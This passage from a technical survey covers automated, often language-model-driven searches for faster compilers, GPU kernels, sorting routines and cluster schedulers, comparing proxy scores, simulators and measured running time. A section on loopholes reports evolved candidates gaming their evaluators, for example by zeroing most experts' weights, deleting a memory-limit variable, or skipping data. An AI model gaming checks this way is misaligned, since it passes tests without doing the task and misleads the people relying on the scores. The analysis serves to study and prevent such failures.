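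Proxy scores avoid most of this noise. Program size can be measured exactly, and the number of instructions executed almost exactly. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) found that running times varied by 12% on average and instruction counts by 0.03%. A third kind of proxy is estimated overhead. Trofin and colleagues proposed to score register allocation, which decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, by counting the extra moves it adds and weighting each by how often that code runs. They preferred not to run benchmarks at all when optimizing for speed.

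### MLGO's inlining for size

Trofin and colleagues at Google started with inlining to reduce program size, because size is easy to measure and the measurements have no noise. They replaced LLVM's rule for deciding whether to inline each call with a small neural network. The network takes 11 numbers as input, such as how many places call the function, and outputs yes or no. The code that carries out the inlining stayed the same, so a bad decision can make a program larger but not incorrect.

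Inlining can enlarge or shrink a program. Suppose a 100-byte function contains a 10-byte call to a 60-byte function. Inlining the call makes the caller 150 bytes long. If other code still calls the 60-byte function, the program grows by 50 bytes. If not, the compiler deletes that function and the program shrinks by 10 bytes.

The network cannot get a score after each decision, because machine code does not exist until later passes have run. Training therefore used the final size of each module, a separately compiled part of the program, as the score for all the decisions in it. Trofin and colleagues compared two training methods on a Google search application with over 28,000 modules. Policy gradient records every decision and makes those from compilations that scored well more likely. Evolution strategies tries random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes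 that scored well.

| | Policy gradient | Evolution strategies | Evolution strategies, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in machine-code size from `-Oz` | 4.95% | 3.74% | 5.94% |
| Parallel data collectors | 100 | 488 | 488 |
| Training time | 12 hours | 60 hours | 150 hours |

Evolution strategies used more than 20 times as much computation as policy gradient to train the same network. Neither method had to run the compiled programs; running them would have added time and noise. The trained networks also shrank programs they had not trained on, and most of the benefit remained after four months of changes to the compiler and the programs.

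These results do not measure speed. *POSET-RL* (2022) notes that the size reductions from `-Oz` generally make programs slower. For mobile software, however, small size can be the goal itself rather than a proxy for something else.

### Magellan and AlphaEvolve's 9%

Magellan, from Google and Cornell University, uses AlphaEvolve to write the inlining rule as C++ code instead of a neural network. A separate tuner chooses the numeric thresholds. The compiler still checks whether each inlining is legal before it applies the rule.

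In the search for small size, the best rule found after a day and a half made Google's search benchmark 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. With the tuner added, the search achieved a reduction of more than 5% in about five hours, because the harness can try new thresholds without rebuilding the compiler. The tuner also cut the share of invalid candidates from over 65% to 13%. The best rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, and it readily inlines functions that have only one caller, in which case the original copy disappears.

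On more than ten other production programs, the new rule reduced size by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network that Google already used. A readable rule can therefore do as well as the network in use, but that network was about two years old, so the comparison does not show that evolved code beats a newly trained one.

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that insights from AlphaEvolve had led to compiler strategies that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. This figure measures size, not speed. The announcement gives no baseline or method and does not mention Magellan, but it probably refers to the 8.79% result, since the figures match and the acknowledgements include several of Magellan's developers.

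Chen and colleagues also searched for a faster inlining rule, using the compiler Clang as the test program. They built Clang with `-O3` and other strong optimizations, which made the baseline hard to beat. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a rule that never inlines and levelled off at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule. A search with Gemini 3 Pro from the same start also failed to beat LLVM's rule. Gemini 3 Pro beat it, by 0.61%, only when it started from the best rule found by the Gemini 2.5 Pro search.

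The tuner tried 40 sets of thresholds in each round, so the best score may overstate the real gain (the winner's curse). If all 40 were equally fast and the noise in each score was 0.28%, the best would still appear about 0.6% faster than the average. The search's scores were repeatedly above zero, which makes some gain more likely. New timings of the final rule against LLVM's, with an error range, would show how large the gain is.

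A similar search for register allocation ended with a rule that gives every value the same priority. It scored 0.15% below LLVM's elaborate rule. Because such a simple rule came that close, the choice of priorities probably has little effect on this workload, and timing can't guide a search among rules whose running times barely differ.

Magellan also worked on XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, where it chose between equivalent versions of a calculation using a model's estimate of their cost. It reduced the estimated cost by 7% compared with hand-written rules, but the saving in running time could be larger or smaller.

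### Pass pipelines scored by running time

Timing is more practical when a search tunes the compiler for one program at a time. *AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to edit the `-O3` pass sequence for each program. The agents read the intermediate code and the compiler's remarks, such as a note that it could not vectorize a loop, and then add, reorder or adjust passes. A checker repairs misspelled pass names and rejects sequences that do not compile. The harness runs each remaining candidate three times and keeps it if its mean time is lower than the best so far.

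The geometric mean speedup over `-O3` was 1.043x on an Intel Core i9 and 1.117x on a Raspberry Pi 5. In one of the paper's examples, profile-guided optimization, which bases its decisions on a recorded run, treated a busy path in a bit-counting program as rarely used and placed its code badly. Measuring running time helped because it exposes such mistakes whatever their cause.

The acceptance rule has no minimum gain, so it can also keep a sequence that measured faster only by chance. Suppose three new sequences are no faster than `-O3` and each run has 2% noise. The mean of three runs then has an error of about 1.2%, and the lowest of the four means (three new sequences plus `-O3`) will be about 1.2% below the true time on average. A bias of that size would matter for the Intel result but much less for the Raspberry Pi result. The comparison with OpenTuner, the older autotuning tool, also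 favors AutoPass in one example, because OpenTuner had only three attempts and normally relies on many more.

Other recent systems give language models similar choices. *ECCO* (2026) uses a model to pick a sequence from over 100 passes to minimize processor cycles. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) lets an agent choose between compiler passes and rewrites by a language model. A rewrite may make changes that no pass can, but it lacks the compiler's protection against incorrect code.

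### GEVO's edits to GPU code

*GEVO* (Liou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) searches the code itself. It compiles GPU kernels to LLVM's intermediate representation and evolves them by copying, deleting, moving, replacing or swapping instructions. A moved instruction often refers to a value that does not exist at its new position, so GEVO substitutes another value of the same type. Even with these repairs, typically only 5% to 30% of single edits passed the tests.

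Each search kept 256 versions of a kernel and ran for 48 hours on an NVIDIA P100. A version's score was its running time in NVIDIA's profiler, and this time varied by less than 1% between runs. In the strict version of the experiment, a kernel's output had to match the original's exactly on the default inputs and on three sets of random inputs. The winner then had to pass on new random inputs.

The 13 programs, from the public benchmark suite Rodinia, ran 49% faster on average. The search found no improvement for three of them, while one, a program that looks up entries in a tree of sorted data, ran 412% faster. If the average is an arithmetic mean, the other 12 programs averaged a gain of only about 19%.

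The 412% gain came from a flaw in the task. One of the tree program's inputs already contained the positions that the kernel was supposed to find, so the search could delete almost the whole kernel. Testing on new inputs from the same generator would not reveal the flaw if those inputs also contained the positions.

Many of the other gains came from removing instructions that make threads wait for each other. In one program, the programmer had included two waits that the calculation did not need. In another, the wait was unnecessary because each group of threads was the size that the chip runs in lockstep. Removing that wait would be unsafe on hardware that doesn't keep those threads in lockstep.

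Liou and colleagues then allowed errors of up to 1%. The average gain rose only from 49.5% to 51.1%, almost entirely because of two programs. The gain for a simulation of chip temperature rose from 27% to 38% after the search removed another wait. Threads could then read out-of-date temperatures from their neighbours, and the output changed slightly from run to run. Liou and colleagues suggest the error stayed small partly because neighbouring points in the test differed by at most about 10 degrees, so their exact values had little effect. Inputs with sharper differences might have exceeded the limit.

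For machine-learning programs, the accuracy of the trained model served as the test of correctness. One edit to a program that learns to recognize handwriting made its training loop stop earlier. The kernel then ran 3.24 times as fast, and accuracy on test images rose from 98.37% to 98.5%.

The result was less favourable for an image network. To save time, the search trained each version for only three passes through the data, and the chosen edit raised training accuracy from 47% to 56%. But after full training, the edited version scored about one percentage point lower on test images than the original. The edited kernel ran 1.79 times as fast, but the original kernel had taken less than 1% of the training time, so the edit shortened training by less than half a percent.

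### AlphaDev's two rewards

AlphaDev builds sorting routines from scratch, one assembly instruction at a time. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) rewarded it for correct output and for either a short program or a low measured running time. The routines are small enough to test on every possible ordering of their inputs, which leaves much less room for error than testing on random inputs.

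The table compares the shortest programs AlphaDev found with the best human-written ones. Its last column gives the correlation between length and running time among correct programs from a second, random search. A value of 1 means running time rises in step with length, and a negative value means longer programs tend to be faster.

| Routine | Human program (instructions) | AlphaDev (instructions) | Correlation of length with time |
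|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 | 1.00 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 | 0.98 |
| Up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 | 0.65 |
| Up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 | −0.02 |
| Up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 | −0.68 |

The first three routines contain no branches, which are points where the next instruction depends on a condition. Every instruction runs exactly once, so a shorter program executes fewer instructions. A routine that accepts different numbers of inputs needs branches, and a longer program can then execute fewer instructions than a shorter one. For example, a 32-instruction program might use two instructions to select one of two separate 15-instruction paths. It would execute 17 instructions, fewer than a 20-instruction program that always runs them all.

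Mankowitz and colleagues used measured time for the branching routines. For each candidate they timed, they took 1,000 measurements across ten machines, each over 10,000 random inputs. They used the fifth percentile, the time that only 5% of readings fall below, because most disturbances make a program slower. For the final comparison they used 100 machines. The new routines took 3.9% to 5.8% less time than the human-written ones.

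AlphaDev measured the running times of fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated and used a neural network to predict the rest. These predictions are a proxy for measured time, but the network learned from real measurements, so the search can correct it during the run.

On a programming-contest problem, rewarding measured running time produced a 29-instruction program that took 12% less time than a 13-instruction program written by a human. The longer program replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. A search for the shortest program would have ranked the human one higher.

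The LLVM project added AlphaDev's sorts for three, four and five numbers to its standard C++ library. For five numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues chose a 43-instruction program over a 42-instruction one because it led to faster C++ code. The new sorts were up to about 70% faster on five numbers but only about 1.7% faster on lists of over 250,000, where the small sorts are a minor part of the work. Mankowitz and colleagues also report that sorting 262,144 floating-point numbers on an Intel Skylake processor took 1.2% longer with the new code.

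### When a proxy agrees with running time

The AlphaDev results suggest that a proxy for running time works if the candidates differ mainly in what the proxy counts. Length works for programs without branches because every instruction runs once and the instructions take similar amounts of time. It fails once candidates can skip code or replace a slow instruction with several quick ones. Counting executed instructions accounts for skipped code, but not for differences in instruction speed or delays from memory.

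A high correlation with running time doesn't show that a proxy can rank programs of similar speed. *COFFE* (2025), a benchmark of the efficiency of machine-written code, reports correlations of 0.96 to 1.0 between instruction count and running time, and recommends the count because it is much steadier. But if programs take between 1 and 100 seconds, a proxy that is off by 5% will correlate almost perfectly with running time and still fail to rank two programs that differ by 2%. The compiler schedule in Chun's FuriosaAI search also failed to separate programs of similar speed.

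Searching can also make a proxy less reliable, because it tends to select candidates that look faster by the proxy than they are. For example, a search that minimizes length among programs that sort up to five numbers moves towards the slower ones.

One compromise is to search with the proxy and measure running time only at the end. Mankowitz and colleagues' random search minimized program length, then timed the correct programs it had found. When it started from a good program, it matched AlphaDev on the sorts without branches. On the branching sorts, even from a good start, it found only slower programs than AlphaDev did, and timing at the end could not find fast programs that the search had never reached.

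## Search over cluster schedulers: simulators and fleet measurements

Searches for better cluster schedulers usually score candidates in a simulator and run only the winner on the real cluster. They can rarely time candidates on the cluster itself, because it is a data centre full of other people's jobs. AlphaDev, by contrast, could readily time sorting routines on a real processor.

### Stranded capacity

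Suppose a cluster has two machines, each with 8 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. Four jobs arrive one after another, and each needs 16 gigabytes. The first two also need 2 cores each, and the last two need 6 cores each. If the scheduler puts the first two jobs on the same machine, they fill its memory and leave 4 cores idle. Engineers call these cores stranded, because no new job can use them without memory. The third job goes to the other machine, and the fourth has to wait. If the scheduler instead puts one of the first two jobs on each machine, all four jobs fit and no capacity is left over.

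The scheduler must place the first two jobs without information about later ones. If the third job had needed a whole machine, putting the first two together would have been better. The best rule therefore depends on the mix of jobs, and a scheduler's score applies only to the workload used to compute it.

A search can score a scheduling policy by how much capacity it leaves unusable, how long jobs wait, how much they cost to run or how many miss their deadlines. These goals can conflict. For example, packing machines tightly wastes little capacity but may leave no room for an urgent job.

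Testing every candidate on a live cluster would put real jobs at risk, because many candidates are bad. It would also be slow, because a poor placement may cause no problem until hours later, when a large job arrives and doesn't fit. The comparison would be unfair too, since two candidates cannot place the same day's jobs on the same machines. A simulator tests every candidate on the same recorded jobs, and does so much faster than a live cluster could.

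### The Borg heuristic

Google's cluster scheduler, Borg, first finds the machines that can run a new job and then ranks them. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve a function that contributes to this ranking. The function receives four numbers: the cores and memory that the job needs, and the cores and memory free on one machine. Let *c* be the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The evolved function is

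$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of free capacity. The last two add up to at least 2, and reach that minimum when the job takes equal shares of the free cores and memory, so the function avoids using up one resource while much of the other stays free. The table applies it to the second job in the example.

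| | Machine 1, with the first job | Machine 2, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Free cores and memory | 6 cores, 16 GB | 8 cores, 32 GB |
| Share of free cores (*c*) | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Share of free memory (*m*) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Score | −4.67 | −3.25 |

The function picks the empty machine, which leaves room for both later jobs. A bad function could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine without room for it, because Borg has already excluded those machines.

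The search started from Google's existing function and scored each candidate in a simulator of the company's data centres, based on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best candidate on more recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing function there too, so Google installed it across its whole fleet. Measurements from the fleet agreed with the simulator and showed that the new function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025, the function had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind.

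The search did not use fleet measurements, so the 0.7% figure is not subject to the winner's curse. However, the figure comes from Google, whose white paper gives no error range and does not explain how the company separated the function's effect from other changes in the fleet. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make the choice. Novikov and colleagues report that the evolved code performed better, but they give no figures for the comparison. They also wanted code that engineers could understand, debug and predict. If Borg puts a job on an unexpected machine, an engineer can calculate this function's four terms by hand.

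### Spot instances, experts and transactions

Researchers at UC Berkeley have applied the same method to problems with published solutions and simulators. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve on 11 problems in networking, databases and distributed systems. They argue that performance problems suit automated search because running a system or simulator on a fixed workload reliably verifies a solution. Their follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), compared OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third search system, GEPA, on ten problems. They ran each system three times with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 3 Pro.

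| Task | Baseline | First paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap cloud machines, one region | Published policy | 7% higher savings | 6% higher savings |
| Cheap cloud machines, several regions | Simple policy by the same researchers | 26% lower cost | 17% lower cost |
| Balancing experts across GPUs | Unpublished code from an AI company | 5x faster | 13x faster |
| Placing language models on GPUs | Published method | 18.5% better | 20.9% better |
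| Ordering database transactions in batches | Published method for a harder problem | 34% less time | 60% less time |

The papers are not always consistent about these headline results. The follow-up, for example, also gives 26% for several regions and 34% for transactions.

The first two tasks concern spot instances, spare machines that cloud companies sell for 60% to 90% less than the usual price but can take back at any moment. A job should use them as much as possible while still meeting its deadline, and each move to a new machine requires some set-up time. The published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job with a steady pace. A job with 6 hours of work and 10 hours to do it should have completed 3 hours of work after 5 hours. A job that falls behind takes any available spot instance, even one that will disappear before the set-up is complete. OpenEvolve's policy tracks how steadily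 spot instances have been available and, if there is time to spare, waits for one that looks stable.

Cheng and colleagues scored these policies in the simulator from the Uniform Progress paper and rejected any policy that missed a deadline. The search used 30% of the recorded availability data. The final figures come from the full set, which seems to include that 30%, so they may be slightly too favourable.

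In the follow-up's repeated runs, the result on the single-region task depended heavily on the search system. Uniform Progress, the published policy, scored 101.7, where lower is better. GEPA averaged 95.7 with Gemini and 99.1 with GPT-5, but OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve did worse than Uniform Progress, with averages between 105.0 and 112.7. OpenEvolve's earlier success came from a search of 400 rounds, compared with 100 here, which may explain part of the difference. On the task with several regions, all six combinations of system and model beat the baseline by 12% to 14%. That result is steadier, but the baseline was a simple extension of Uniform Progress that tries the regions in turn.

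The expert-balancing task is closer to a kernel search because its score includes a measured running time. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its small networks, the experts, over many GPUs, and a GPU with too many popular experts makes the others wait. A balancing program copies popular experts and assigns the copies to GPUs. The score gives equal weight to the simulated balance and the program's own running time. The researchers had to isolate the runs because other work changed the measured times.

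The winning programs assign experts to GPUs in a zigzag order. With loads of 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1 and three GPUs, the first three experts go to GPUs 1, 2 and 3 and the next three to GPUs 3, 2 and 1, so each GPU has a load of 10. The AI company's program used a similar pattern and took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's version took 3.7 milliseconds with the same balance, and ShinkaEvolve's later version took 1.51 milliseconds, a 13x speedup over the company's program. That speedup is a best case, because only one of the six combinations had a better average combined score than the human baseline over three runs.

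In the transaction task, a database reorders its operations so that fewer of them compete for the same data. When the search ran under the same limits as the published method, it only rediscovered that method, which the model had probably seen in training. It found a better one when it could plan a whole batch in advance and spend more time on the plan. The published method is a weak baseline for the batch problem because it had neither advantage.

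### Overfitting and loopholes in the simulators

Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the failures in 420 records from their searches. About a third were programs that crashed or exceeded their budget, and roughly half were searches that stopped making progress. The rest were programs that ran but did not solve the problem, and some of those scored well.

One candidate for the expert-balancing task achieved high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. In the model-placement task, a candidate deleted the variable that held the GPU's memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued as if memory were unlimited. In a task about copying data between clouds, another candidate cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. Scoring by simulation leaves no timer to manipulate, but a candidate can still gain from a missing rule or from access to the simulator's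 code.

The researchers now require at least one copy of every expert. They also found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file, so they recommend limiting edits to marked parts of the code. The Borg function is an extreme case of this restriction because it can only return a score for a machine. These failures weaken the claim that performance problems come with reliable verifiers, since the simulators became reliable only after someone found and closed the loopholes.

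Overfitting was the other recurring problem. Spot-instance policies did worse on new data when the search had used only one pattern of availability. Too much detail in the feedback could also hurt. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, policies cut costs by 7.7% when the model was given only the average cost, 13.0% when it was also given the five worst scenarios, and 10.2% when it was given a full breakdown for every recording. They attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting.

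Simulated scores can be noisy too. One network simulator started its data flows at random times within 10 milliseconds, and GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of the proposals on that task. Cheng and colleagues warn that such noise can make a search reject valid improvements and recommend using the median of several evaluations.

### Schedulers inside a single computer

Every computer also has its own scheduler, which decides which program runs on which processor core and when. A bad scheduler affects only that computer, so a search can test candidates on a running system. Linux lets users load a custom scheduler into the running kernel, the central part of the operating system, after an automatic verifier checks the code for safety.

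*Towards Agentic OS* (2025) reports that simply asking a language model for a basic scheduler took 33 minutes and $6, and that the result often made the computer slower. In *MorphSched*, Zhang and Xiong (2026) give the model a fixed code framework and goals based on how the target programs behave under Linux's standard scheduler. They tested the resulting schedulers in 120 combinations of machine, workload and interfering program. The schedulers passed the verifier and stayed stable without manual changes to their code. Candidates need to be stable before a search can time them on a real machine, but stability doesn't show that they are faster.

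### What a simulator leaves out

A simulated score is a proxy, like code size in the compiler searches. Some of its errors come from behaviour that the simulator omits. A simulator that counts only cores and memory will not penalize a placement in which two jobs slow each other down by competing for the disk. The transaction simulator gives every operation the same duration, although a real database reads much faster from memory than from disk.

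The detail a simulator needs also depends on what the search can change, as Cheng and colleagues point out. A spot-instance simulator that ignores set-up time may rank policies correctly if they all switch machines equally often. If the search can change how often they switch, it may settle on a policy that switches constantly, because switching causes no delay in the simulator.

Recorded workloads also go out of date. A rule tuned to last year's jobs may strand more capacity when a new kind of job becomes common.

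Recordings also don't capture how a new policy would change demand. In a simulator that replays a recording, each job arrives at its original time whatever the scheduler does. Real users may wait for one job to finish before they submit the next, so a better scheduler can lead them to submit jobs sooner and increase the load. Similarly, if many customers adopted the evolved policy for spot instances, they would compete for the same stable machines, which would become scarcer than in the recordings. More recordings of the old system would not reveal this effect.

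### Testing a new policy before full deployment

Cheng and colleagues suggest a series of evaluators, from a quick cost model through increasingly detailed simulators to the real system. Engineers can also use four common checks before a policy controls a whole fleet.

| Check | How it works | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out recordings | The simulator scores the winner on jobs the search did not use | Overfitting to the search's own data | Anything the simulator omits |
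| Shadow run | The new policy receives live jobs and records its choices, but the old policy places the jobs | Crashes, slow decisions and unexpected inputs | The effects of its own placements |
| Staged rollout | The new policy controls a few clusters, then more | Serious faults, before they spread | Small gains or losses |
| A/B comparison | Randomly chosen clusters use the new policy while the others keep the old one | The average gain under real conditions | Effects that appear only when every cluster switches |

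Later recordings make a stronger first check than a random sample from the same weeks, because they also test whether the policy works on newer jobs. A shadow run can show how often the two policies choose different placements, but not which placement is better. The old policy still makes every placement, so the new one is never tested on a cluster state that its own decisions produced.

An A/B comparison of two scheduling policies should divide the fleet by cluster, not by job. If both policies placed jobs on the same machines, one could fill gaps left by the other, and the comparison would no longer measure how well each policy works on its own.

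Detecting a small gain requires many clusters. Suppose the share of stranded capacity varies between clusters with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the new policy lowers that share by 0.7 points. A two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate needs about 130 clusters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Comparing each cluster with its own earlier results can reduce that number if each cluster's share is steady over time.

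For Borg, Novikov and colleagues describe a test on later data and a measurement after deployment, but no shadow run, staged rollout or A/B comparison. If Google only compared the fleet before and after the change, a shift in the workload could account for some of the 0.7%. The measurement's agreement with the simulator makes a large error of this kind less likely.

### Write amplification in Spanner

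Other infrastructure searches use measures other than running time or the share of stranded capacity. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had reduced write amplification in Spanner, Google's distributed database, by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount in the original request. Spanner writes new data in sorted batches and later merges them into larger ones, a process called compaction, which writes some of the same data again. If an application saves 1 gigabyte and the database writes 10 gigabytes in total, the write amplification is 10, and a 20% reduction brings it to 8.

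AlphaEvolve changed the heuristics that control compaction in Spanner, which is a scheduling problem because the database must decide what to merge and when. Write amplification is calculated from bytes written, which avoids much of the noise in timing measurements, because another program on the same machine can delay a write without changing its size. But a database can reduce write amplification by merging less often, which leaves more separate batches to search and can slow down reads. The announcement gives no read times, workload or measurement method, so the 20% reduction in write amplification is not evidence that Spanner became faster overall.
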